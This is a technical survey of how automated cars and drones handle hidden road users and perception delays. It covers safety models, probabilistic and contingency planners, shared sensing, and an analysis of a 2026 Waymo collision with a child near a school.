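According to Graubohm and colleagues, a 2022 EU regulation requires an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction, which they think is physically impossible in some cases. For example, a car travelling at 30 km/h that takes 0.3 seconds to start braking covers 2.5 metres in that time. If the pedestrian appears 3 metres ahead, the car slows by less than 2 km/h before impact.

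### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, took another approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for when an automated car is to blame for a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced the rules, which let a car assume that others will behave reasonably. On a road with a pavement where cars have priority, the car need not expect a pedestrian to run into the road without warning. But right of way is "given, not taken", so the car must still brake if someone enters the road at a safe distance.

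For limited visibility, RSS starts a clock at the exposure time, the moment at which the car could first see the pedestrian. Graubohm and colleagues set out two conditions from Mobileye's documents, and the car avoids blame only if it meets both:

- It stops accelerating at the exposure time.
- Its average speed between exposure and collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

If someone walking at 1.6 m/s appears 1 metre from a car's path, a collision could follow 0.625 seconds later. With 0.3 seconds of latency and braking of 7 m/s², the car must be travelling at no more than about 8 km/h when the person appears to stop in time. Graubohm and colleagues similarly conclude that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's safety model, may require less than 10 km/h near occlusions. They also find Mobileye's position contradictory, since the company dismisses as "too defensive" the idea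 of slowing down in case a very fast runner emerges from any gap between parked cars.

The first assumption to fail is that the hidden person will behave reasonably, since young children often don't. Graubohm and colleagues point out that drivers in Germany may rely on pedestrians to follow the rules only if they are adults without clear signs of impaired judgement. A car can't tell whether a person it hasn't seen is an adult. The comparison of speeds also allows the car a higher average speed before it is to blame if the pedestrian is moving faster. That may be a defensible way to divide responsibility, but a running child is harder to avoid than a walking one.

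### Putting a probability on someone unseen

A planner can estimate how likely a hidden space is to be occupied instead of assuming that it is. One way is to add phantom agents, imaginary road users placed where real ones might emerge. The software gives each phantom a speed and a probability, predicts its motion as it would for a detected pedestrian, and penalises each path by the probability of a collision times its severity. A phantom beside a school gate at 8 a.m. might get a much higher probability than one behind a van on an industrial estate at midnight. Some planners give phantoms no probability and only expand the area they could reach, which is a version of the reachable sets above.

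The probability that someone will emerge from a hidden place is hard to estimate. If someone steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 passes, a record of 1,000 passes will contain no such event 99% of the time. A developer with that record can't tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or ten times higher. Graubohm and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the remaining risk without knowing how often pedestrians enter the lane from hidden places in the area where the car operates.

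Phantoms alone also don't make the car's planner favour actions that give a better view. The planner can account for the benefit of a better view by using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of decisions in which the true state of the world is unknown. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state, and this set of probabilities is called its belief. For each action, it calculates what the car might observe next, how the belief would change, and which action it would then choose. An action that reveals more of the road therefore has value even if it brings the car no closer to its destination.

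Suppose a planner assigns a 5% chance to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and treats a collision as equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay. Driving past at normal speed then has an expected penalty of 50 seconds, and crawling past has a penalty of 8. Edging forward for a better view takes 2 seconds, plus another 5 if someone is there and the car has to wait, which averages 2.25. A planner that ignores future observations considers only the first two options, so it crawls. A POMDP planner accounts for what the car could see after moving, so it edges forward first and usually drives on.

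In the same calculation, if the estimated chance is 0.05% instead of 5%, driving straight past carries an average penalty of only half a second, and the planner no longer slows down to look. An estimate that is too low can therefore remove the caution altogether, whereas a worst-case planner would still slow down.

The number of possible states and observations grows too quickly for a planner to evaluate them all, so practical planners examine only a random sample of futures. Nyberg and colleagues warn that this sampling handles rare events poorly. If a dangerous event has a probability of one in a thousand and the planner draws 500 futures, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes the event.

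*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) proposes remedies for two of these weaknesses. Its planner represents its uncertainty with many hypothetical pedestrians, each with a position, a speed and a weight. In some futures, it makes a small share of them behave erratically, by surging forward, freezing or turning back, so that random sampling doesn't leave these cases out.

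Their other remedy keeps the belief from fading too soon. The motion model may predict that a hypothetical pedestrian should have walked into view by now. When nobody appears, an ordinary update lowers the weight of that hypothesis, and after a few seconds the software treats the space as almost certainly empty. But a real person may be standing still behind the van. As long as the original hiding place is out of view, Chen and colleagues therefore return the hypothetical pedestrian to its starting point instead of lowering its weight. This discards a little evidence, since a person who intended to cross at once would have appeared, but it prevents the car from speeding up merely because time has passed. In their simulations, the complete planner had significantly fewer collisions than the rule-based, reactive and learned planners they compared it with. However, they tuned it to one kind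 of scene, a potential pedestrian near a single obstruction, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform on a busy street.

### Keeping a safe way out

Contingency planning uses both a forecast of what will probably happen and a worst-case set of what could happen. The car plans to keep moving as if nobody will emerge from the hidden area, but it never enters a state from which it couldn't stop in time if somebody did.

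Nyberg and colleagues build such a planner as a tree. Each branch is a possible speed profile for the next stretch of road and must pass two tests before the software extends it. In the "hope" test, the branch must avoid a collision if visible traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges. In the "prepare" test, the car must be able to brake to a stop from the end of the branch without touching any place that visible or hidden traffic could reach. The planner follows the best-scoring path that passed both tests for a fifth of a second, then builds a new tree. If no branch passes, the car carries out the emergency stop verified in the previous round. The car always has a verified way to stop, as long as it starts in a safe state and the computed sets of places that traffic could reach are large enough.

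They tested the planner in a simulation of a single lane that runs over the crest of a hill. The car approaches at 14 m/s, aims for 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can see 50 metres ahead at first, but only 15 metres at the crest. With their fifth of a second of delay and braking of 5 m/s², the sight-distance formula gives a limit of about 41 km/h at the crest. They ran three planners, each with and without a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it:

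- A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and could not stop in time for the stationary vehicle.
- The same planner with a safety filter, which checks each plan and overrides it if necessary, stopped just in time. But it also braked hard when the road was clear, and then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.
- The contingency planner slowed down gradually before the crest, so the filter never had to intervene, and it stopped for the vehicle when there was one.

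The filter and the contingency planner both avoided the collision. Planning ahead made the drive smoother, which matters because needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end crash. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) similarly checks a backup manoeuvre against predictions of where hidden obstacles could be.

Nyberg and colleagues state that they assume perfect perception within the car's line of sight, and this assumption is likely to be the first to fail in real traffic. If the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian, the planner treats her position as empty and may route its "safe" branch through it. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin around the edge of the visible area as hidden too. This would help with a pedestrian at the edge of a van, but not with one the detector misses in the middle of its view because of glare. Their test had one lane, no steering and no pedestrians, so it shows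 that the principle works more than how well it would work in a city.

### Which hidden road users matter

Cautious planners are slow in large part because they treat all blind spots alike. *What's Hidden Matters* (Chahe, Naes and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Honda Research Institute and Drexel University, tested whether vision-language models can identify the hidden road users that matter most to the car's plan and describe the risk.

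To define what matters, they used a measure called Planning KL-divergence (PKL). It compares the planner's output when it knows about all road users, A, with its output when it knows only about the visible ones, V:

PKL(V) = Σ KL[ p(x(t+Δ) | A) ‖ p(x(t+Δ) | V) ], summed over 0 < Δ ≤ T

Here x(t+Δ) is the position of the car at a time Δ after the present moment t, T is the length of the period considered, and p is the probability that a learned planner assigns to each position. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

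KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P ln(P/Q)

As a simplified example, suppose the planner would brake with 90% probability if its input included a hidden lorry, and 20% if it didn't. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. For a hidden car parked on the far side of the road, the two plans would be the same, so the divergence would be zero.

Each hidden road user h then gets a score for how much knowing about it would reduce the divergence:

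Gain(h) = PKL(V) − PKL(V ∪ {h})

Chahe and colleagues applied this to nuScenes, a public dataset of city drives with labelled road users. They counted a road user as hidden if less than 40% of it was visible, so many of their examples are partly occluded rather than out of sight. They took 1,250 two-second windows from the scenes with the highest PKL, 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. Images from six cameras at three moments in each window gave 22,500 in total.

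GPT-5 wrote the reference annotations. For each moment, it received the images and the hidden road user's true class and bounding box. It described the visual cue to the road user's presence, what was blocking the view, what the road user would probably do, how urgent the risk was and which direction it was in. The models under test had to describe the same things without the class or the box.

Before fine-tuning, the best model was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with an average accuracy of 0.440 over seven categories. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 0.438. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 training windows improved every model it was applied to. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 rose from 0.374 to 0.594, the best result. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.478, higher than the 72-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

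Training on scenes with high PKL also worked better than training on randomly chosen hidden road users. The accuracy of Qwen (7 billion parameters) rose from 0.405 to 0.543 and that of InternVL (8 billion) from 0.429 to 0.565, a relative gain of about a third. But the test windows also came from the top of the PKL ranking, so part of this gain may come from training on scenes that resemble the test.

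Some of the individual scores are weaker than the averages. Several models scored exactly 0.548 on urgency and 0.388 on a related measure, F1. A model would get these two scores if it always gave the same urgency level and that level was correct in 54.8% of cases. The best fine-tuned model scored barely higher on urgency, at 0.556. It named the right direction, perhaps the most useful item for a planner, in just under half of cases.

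Another problem is that GPT-5 wrote the references knowing what was hidden and where, so it could find a "cue" that nobody would have noticed beforehand. For most categories, high accuracy therefore means agreement with GPT-5's explanation, which may be wrong. Chahe and colleagues checked a subset by hand and acknowledge that relying on one model may build its biases into the data.

PKL also depends on the planner used to calculate it. If that planner responds too weakly to cyclists, a hidden cyclist will get a low score. A car can't calculate PKL on the road because the formula requires the true list of hidden road users, so the vision-language model has to predict the score from cues.

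Chahe and colleagues have not yet connected the models to a planner and tested whether the planner then drives more safely. The present evidence supports using such a model, at most, to make a planner more careful in particular places. Using it to rule out danger in a blind spot would be much riskier, since a wrong answer would remove the protection that a worst-case method provides.

### A second viewpoint

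All the methods described so far make better use of what one car can see. Shared sensing adds measurements from another source, such as a roadside unit (a fixed sensor with a radio) or another vehicle with a clear view behind the van.

Narri, Alanwar and colleagues (2025), in *Situational awareness using set-based estimation and vehicular communication*, tested a way of combining sensor measurements with the lorry maker Scania, at a pedestrian crossing hidden by a parked vehicle. Each sensor gives an area that should contain the pedestrian, rather than a single point. The software expands the previous area to allow for how far the pedestrian may have walked, keeps the part that agrees with the new measurement, and then takes the overlap of the areas from all the sensors. If every area contains the pedestrian, so does the overlap, which is at least as precise as any single area.

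The simulations covered the scene with and without a pedestrian, and with and without reports from a roadside unit and another vehicle. Without the reports, the automated vehicle stopped near the obstruction whether or not a pedestrian was there. With them, it stopped about 5 metres from the pedestrian when there was one and otherwise drove on at its normal speed. Shared sensing thus removed the needless stop, which a single vehicle cannot do by being more cautious.

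Tests with Scania vehicles on a track confirmed that the communication can be fast enough in the open. The units sent ten messages a second, each of about 100 bytes, with an average radio delay of 0.02 seconds. Processing the sensor data took much longer, about 0.2 seconds. With up to 0.1 seconds between messages, the information can be about 0.3 seconds old, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves about half a metre in that time. Narri and colleagues enlarged the reported areas to allow for the processing time. Unlike a city street, the track had no buildings to block the signal.

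The sender and receiver must also agree on their positions and orientations. If a roadside unit's orientation is wrong by one degree, it misplaces a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres, which can put a pedestrian who is on the kerb in the lane, or the reverse. The overlap method is sensitive to such errors because one misplaced area can exclude the pedestrian's true position. Narri and colleagues assume that no unit makes a false detection, and they leave groups of pedestrians and communication failures to later work.

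Shared sensor data can reveal a hidden person only if another vehicle or a roadside unit can see them. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024) measures the need for shared data by counting moments when a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist come dangerously close while another vehicle blocks the view between them. Suppose three other vehicles have a clear view of the hidden person. If one vehicle in ten shares its data, the chance that at least one of the three does is 27%. If half share, it is 88%. Early buyers therefore get little benefit from other cars, which is an argument for starting with roadside units at known dangerous crossings.

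The hardest requirement is trust, and it matters most when a message reports that nobody is there. In the simulation without a pedestrian, the outside units monitored the crossing and detected no one, and the vehicle drove on. But a unit also reports no one when it has missed a pedestrian, and it sends nothing if its radio has failed. A digital signature can prove which device sent a message, but not that the device's camera was clean. A usable all-clear would have to specify which area the sender can see, when it observed that area and how reliably it detects people there.

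Because a false all-clear can kill someone while a false warning causes a needless stop, a cautious developer might let outside messages add hidden pedestrians to the car's model of its surroundings but never remove them. This would be safer against faulty or forged messages, but the car would again stop at every blind crossing, even when nobody is waiting.

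## Whether a collision with someone who steps out could have been avoided

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had hurried into the road from between two vehicles, a situation that planning for hidden road users is meant to cover. The car was travelling at about 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked to under 6 mph before it struck her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

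Waymo cites the low impact speed as evidence that its car did better than a human driver would have. Critics reply that the car should have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. Both could be right, since the car could have reacted better than a human driver once she appeared and still have been going too fast beforehand.

### What investigators have reported

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. It says the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. The document opened the agency's investigation five days after the collision. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes the details of the collision to Waymo's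 report to NHTSA.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. Its preliminary account of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), differs on where the girl came from. The Waymo had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at the junction the Waymo had just left. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead. The Waymo was coming from the front of the queue and passed the Suburban, a large SUV, just before reaching the gap, so the Suburban almost certainly hid her.

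The difference affects what a driver could have expected. A double-parked SUV may be empty, but cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time probably hold children who are about to get out. But passengers don't usually leave a car that is waiting at a stop sign and cross the opposite lane. Under the NTSB's version, a driver had more reason to expect children near the road, though perhaps less reason to expect one from that particular gap. Axios reported that, according to police, she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

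The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The Waymo may still have obeyed the 15 mph limit, because accelerating at about 1 m/s² after the zone ended would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph before it braked.

Neither agency has announced final findings, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars determine the speed limit in school zones, how they recognise groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

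### The argument from reaction

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post published days after the collision, makes an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. The car could not detect the girl until she began to emerge from behind the SUV.
2. It then detected her immediately and braked hard.
3. A fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.
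4. The car therefore made the collision less severe than a human driver would have.

The NTSB's account supports the claim that the car could not have seen the child earlier, and the drop in speed from 17 to under 6 mph is consistent with hard braking. The comparison with a human driver depends on a model and on what "same situation" means. Waymo's model driver evidently starts from the car's position and speed when responding to the child, so the comparison can't show whether a human would have approached more slowly.

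Waymo's post does not call the collision unavoidable, but Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, used that word about a collision six days earlier. The driver of a parked vehicle had opened a door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi. Zoox said the robotaxi identified the door and tried to avoid it, "but contact was unavoidable" (quoted in Koopman, 2026, *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*). The collision may have slightly injured the driver's hand.

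A collision is unavoidable in this sense if nothing the car could have done after the hazard appeared would have prevented contact. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of a car, marks a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s², along the car's recorded path and from its recorded speed, can't prevent an at-fault collision within four seconds.

Speed has a large effect on the result. If a stationary object is a time τ ahead of a car at speed v, the distance available is v·τ and the braking distance is v²/(2a). The car can stop in time only if

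v ≤ 2aτ

With τ at half a second and a at 8 m/s², the limit is 8 m/s, or about 18 mph. An object half a second ahead is therefore avoidable at 17 mph but not at 25. In the benchmark, 22% of samples in one dataset and 28% in another were unavoidable at that look-ahead time, and none were at longer ones. Taking speed as given makes sense in a test of reactions because the model under test did not set the speed, whereas a robotaxi on the road did.

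### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's post does not name the model behind its figure of 14 mph. Koopman thinks the company's reasoning resembles its NIEON model, which represents an imaginary driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with this driver in test scenarios where a conflict arises. The company measures how well each avoids collisions and how well each avoids collisions that cause injury.

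The model driver's response time R depends on the ramp-up time r, roughly the time over which the situation develops from normal to clearly dangerous:

R = b + m·r

Researchers fitted this line to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. A child who darts out gives a short ramp-up time and therefore a fast response, while a car ahead that slows gradually gives a long ramp-up time and a slower response. Lowering b makes the model driver respond faster at every ramp-up time, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

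NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, since it models a driver who never looks at a phone or drives drunk. But Waymo describes these tests as "responder-only", meaning they measure what a driver does once there is a conflict, so a good result does not show that the whole drive was safe. The tests do not have to cover everything, because Waymo combines them with other methods when it decides whether its software is acceptable.

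The difference between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to a small difference in when braking starts. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. If both drivers brake equally hard, the model human starts braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so if Waymo's estimate is right, the girl was much better off with the faster reaction.

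### The speed chosen before the child appears

Koopman objects that the comparison starts too late. By the time the child is visible, the car's speed is already set, and much of careful driving is choosing a suitable speed beforehand. He wants to compare the robotaxi with a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the "contextual risk", the danger apparent from the surroundings before any particular person is in the way. He argues that a child appearing from between vehicles is an ordinary event at a school during drop-off, and that a driver should prepare for it.

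The same objection applies to Zoox. If someone has just parked in a busy shopping street, or is still sitting in the car, a careful driver may slow down or move left within the lane. A car door extends only about a metre, so a passing car with enough room can steer clear of it without braking. Koopman notes that Zoox has not released its video, so outsiders can't tell whether there were signs that the door might open or enough room to avoid it.

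Koopman treats both companies as claiming that a crash was unavoidable, but Waymo claimed only a milder impact. Its comparison is still flawed, because it also takes the approach speed as given.

Koopman also contrasts the careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". The NTSB later reported that the Waymo was 8 mph below the limit when the girl ran out, which does not fit that picture. But this doesn't show that the car was being cautious, because it had recently turned a corner and just left the 15 mph zone, so it may still have been accelerating to the 25 mph limit. Koopman argues that a company will tell the most favourable story it can, and that it deserves no credit for precautions it doesn't claim. Waymo's post does not mention slowing down for the school or the queue. This is some evidence that the car did not, but a short blog post could easily leave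 it out.

### How much slower would have been enough

A car that brakes with constant deceleration a over a distance s reaches the end of that distance at a speed u given by

u² = v² − 2as

For the Waymo, v was about 17 mph and u at most about 6, so 2as was 17² − 6² = 253, in squared miles per hour. With the same braking over the same distance, a slower car would just have stopped if its initial speed was

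√253 ≈ 15.9 mph

The calculation doesn't require the deceleration or the distance, because the observed loss of speed already combines them. On these figures, approaching about 1 mph slower would have been enough to avoid the collision. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the car would have stopped about 40 centimetres short.

The answer is less precise than it looks, because Waymo gives the first speed as "approximately" 17 mph and the second as "under" 6. If the car started at 16.5 or 17.5 mph, the answer would be 15.4 or 16.4. If it started at 17 mph but hit at 4 instead of 6, the answer would be 16.5. The formula also assumes constant braking, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force, and it assumes both cars start braking at the same point on the road. With the same reaction time, a slower car would travel less far before braking, so it would have slightly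 more room to stop.

The formula also leaves out the girl's movement. She was crossing from the car's left, and the car hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A child running at 10 km/h covers 28 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A car that arrived slightly later might have missed her even if it hadn't stopped.

Comparing the effects of approach speed and reaction time requires more assumptions. Suppose the girl became visible 5.9 metres before the point of impact, and both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the automated car after 0.3 seconds and the human after 0.6. These values reproduce Waymo's figures of 6 and 14 mph, but other combinations would too.

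| Approach speed | Impact speed if braking starts after 0.3 s | Impact speed if braking starts after 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the posted limit) | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | under 1 mph |

Under these assumptions, a human driver approaching at 13 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph, despite taking twice as long to react. But a human driving at the posted limit would have hit her at full speed. So whether the Waymo outperformed a human driver depends heavily on the human's speed, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

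This does not make 16 mph a safe speed for passing a school queue. If the girl had run out a quarter of a second later, a car travelling at 16 mph would have been 1.8 metres closer when she appeared and would have hit her at about 11 mph. The 15.9 mph figure applies only to the moment when this girl ran out. A slightly lower speed could have prevented this collision, but that does not show that driving at 17 mph was careless.

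### Hindsight, clean records and the cost of driving slowly

A fair judgement would ask what speed suits every such queue, without knowing whether anyone will run out. A case that rests on the 16 mph calculation is open to the objection of hindsight, because it is unfair to pick the one speed that would have worked and then blame the driver for not choosing it. We now know which gap the girl came through, but all the gaps in the queue looked much alike from the approaching car. The objection is weaker against Koopman, whose evidence was available beforehand. It was drop-off time, and the car had itself just dropped someone off in front of the school.

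Another reply is that cars pass enormous numbers of parked and queuing vehicles without anyone stepping out. That rate matters, but it depends on which vehicles are counted. Thousands of uneventful passes along a residential street at noon are weak evidence about a school street at 8:30, because few of the cars parked on the residential street had a child about to get out.

Slow driving also has drawbacks. The simulated car dropped below walking pace at each parked vehicle, and other drivers might overtake a slow car dangerously. These drawbacks are much smaller if a car slows down only beside a school queue. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 adds 5.5 seconds. If a child ran out once in 100,000 such passes, the total delay would be about 150 hours for each child who ran out. If it happened once in 1,000, the delay would be about an hour and a half. Either rate could be realistic,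 and a company with Waymo's mileage can estimate the true one better than its critics can.

A robotaxi company could also avoid schools at certain times. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Suspending rides during those hours would remove the risk from Waymo's cars, but some passengers would presumably travel instead with human drivers, who react more slowly and may drive faster.

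Riggs, who directs an initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defends Waymo on this ground. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he points out that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The table supports his point about severity. However, he compares Waymo's cars with drivers who break the law, and a robotaxi can be safer than those drivers without being as careful as it should be.

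### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains a standard close to Koopman's. It requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This rules out the average driver as a benchmark, because the average includes people who drive dangerously.

The phrase also has a history in British road law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider the circumstances the driver could be expected to be aware of, as well as those the driver knew about. A school at drop-off time is one such circumstance, even when no children are visible. NIEON fixes the driver's attention and reaction time, whereas the legal standard also covers the driver's choice of speed.

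A robotaxi can therefore exceed the standard in one part of driving and fall short of it in another. The Act leaves open how to weigh the two, because a "level of safety" could describe performance over millions of miles rather than conduct in a single collision. Koopman argues that the public will judge robotaxis crash by crash, regardless of their overall safety record.

NHTSA is asking a similar question about the Santa Monica collision, although British law does not apply there. Its investigation covers whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the presence of young pedestrians, and whether it kept to posted limits. Obeying the limit does not settle whether the car was cautious enough, because the limit rose from 15 to 25 mph at a line on the road and the queue of cars bringing children to school extended past that line.

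The speeds of other drivers on the same street would be useful evidence. If drivers who were plainly taking care passed the queue at 10 or 12 mph, the Waymo's 17 mph would look too fast, however quickly it braked. If they passed at 17 mph or more, Waymo's comparison with an attentive human would be much stronger. The school's surveillance camera may have recorded some of these drivers that morning.

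## Motion blur, processing delay and obstacle avoidance in fast drone flight

A vehicle can hit an obstacle in plain view if its motion blurs the image or its software detects the obstacle too late. The problem is most acute for small drones, which fly close to branches and wires, tilt and turn sharply, and can't carry the sensors and computers that fit in a car.

### How motion distorts a measurement

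A camera collects light for a short time, the exposure, and anything that moves across the view in that time leaves a streak. An object X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres away appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. If the camera moves sideways at speed v during an exposure t, X changes by v·t, so the streak has a length of

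b = f·v·t/Z

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a speed of 10 m/s, an exposure of 10 ms and a distance of 5 metres, the streak is 12 pixels long. A wire 10 mm thick at that distance is only 1.2 pixels wide, so it covers each pixel in the streak for about a tenth of the exposure. A black wire against a bright sky then appears as a band roughly 10% darker than the sky, and a detector trained on sharp images may miss it. Cutting the exposure to 1 ms shortens the streak to 1.2 pixels, but the camera then collects only a tenth of the light, so images taken at dusk are dark and noisy.

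Blur also depends on the direction of motion. A wire that lies along the direction of travel smears along its own length, so it stays sharp. An obstacle dead ahead hardly smears, because flying towards it makes its image grow rather than shift. Rotation causes more trouble because its effect doesn't shrink with distance. A drone that yaws at 200 degrees a second shifts the middle of the image by 21 pixels in 10 ms, whether the scene is 2 metres away or 200. Drones tilt to change direction, so the image tends to blur just as the drone starts to dodge an obstacle.

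Many inexpensive cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads out the image one row at a time. If the readout takes 20 ms and the image moves at 1,200 pixels a second, as in the example above, a vertical pole shifts by 24 pixels between the top and bottom rows and appears to lean. A detector may still recognise the pole, but the distortion does more harm to software that calculates distances or the drone's own movement by assuming that all rows were captured at the same instant. Gyroscope data can be used to correct for rotation, but correcting for sideways movement requires the distance to each object, which is often what the software is trying to find. A global-shutter camera exposes all rows at once, which prevents this distortion but not motion blur.

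Lidar also records the points in a single scan at different moments. A scanner that turns ten times a second takes 0.1 seconds per turn, and at 20 m/s the car carrying it travels 2 metres in that time. Software can correct each point for the car's own motion, which wheel sensors and gyroscopes measure well, but it can't correct for another vehicle's motion until it is tracking that vehicle. The remaining error is usually small. If another car fills 20 degrees of the view, the beam crosses it in under 6 ms, and at 15 m/s that car moves only 8 centimetres. But if the car straddles the direction where one turn ends and the next begins, the points on one side of that boundary are 0.1 seconds older than those on the other, and the two parts of the car are misaligned by 1.5 metres.

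Waiting for a complete turn also delays everything that follows. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) describes an earlier system that cuts each turn into slices and processes each one separately. With four slices, the software would wait 25 ms for new data instead of 100 ms, but a slice would sometimes contain only part of an object.

### Correct detections that arrive late

A detector that takes 0.7 seconds to process an image reports where a car was 0.7 seconds ago. Standard tests don't penalise this because they compare each output with the image it came from. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a benchmark that, at every frame of a video, compares the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are at that moment.

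The test ran detectors on 24 street videos at 30 frames a second, using one graphics processor. The score was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws fewer false boxes and places boxes more accurately.

| Set-up | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, compared with the image it processed | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, compared with the present scene | 700 ms | 6.2 |
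| Fast detector, images at a fifth of full scale | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mid-speed detector, half scale | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting added | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, at three-quarter scale | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The score fell from 38.0 to 6.2 because it depends on how well each box overlaps its object. If a car's box is 100 pixels wide and the car crosses the image at 200 pixels a second, a box that is 0.7 seconds old no longer overlaps the car. With a delay of 57 ms, the overlap is still about 0.8. The fast detector was rarely late, but it missed most of the smaller objects because its images had been shrunk.

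The gain from better timing came from letting the processor sit idle until a new frame arrived. Frames arrive every 33 ms, so a detector that starts on a fresh frame and takes 57 ms finishes when the newest frame is 24 ms old. If it starts on that frame at once, its next result will be 81 ms old on completion, compared with 57 ms if it waits 10 ms for the next frame.

Forecasting helped most. A Kalman filter extrapolated each box to the present, and with this correction for the delay, a slower but more accurate detector became the better choice. Li and colleagues also simulated unlimited processors, but the score rose only to 20.3, because extra processors let the software start work on every frame without finishing any frame sooner. Small objects still scored only 4.0, and these are often the distant objects that a fast vehicle most needs to find.

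These scores are out of date because the hardware and detectors are old. Later detectors finish before the next frame arrives, so the software has to forecast only one frame ahead. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that this makes the task much simpler. *Transtreaming* (2024) handles varying delays by predicting several future frames and picking the one that matches the actual delay, and its tests covered four kinds of hardware. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the benchmark to three-dimensional positions and to moments between frames.

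This work has made a fixed delay much less damaging for objects that keep moving as they were. It can't help with an object that has just appeared and so has no track, and a forecast of what a road user will do can be wrong.

### How fast a drone can safely fly

In *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), at the University of Zurich, worked out how latency limits the speed of a robot among obstacles. In their model, the obstacles stand still, and the robot keeps its forward speed and dodges sideways to avoid losing time. The robot can apply only a limited force to steer.

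A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities: the sensing range s, the latency τ, the sideways acceleration a, and the sideways distance r that the drone must move to clear the obstacle. At speed v, the drone reaches the obstacle s/v seconds after it comes into range. The drone loses τ seconds to latency, and moving r metres sideways from rest takes √(2r/a) seconds. To get clear in time, it must keep to

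v ≤ s / (τ + √(2r/a))

With a range of 5 metres and half a metre to move, the limits are as follows.

| Latency | Limit at a = 10 m/s² | Limit at a = 40 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 12.0 m/s | 19.4 m/s |
| 30 ms | 14.4 m/s | 26.6 m/s |
| 3.5 ms | 15.6 m/s | 30.9 m/s |

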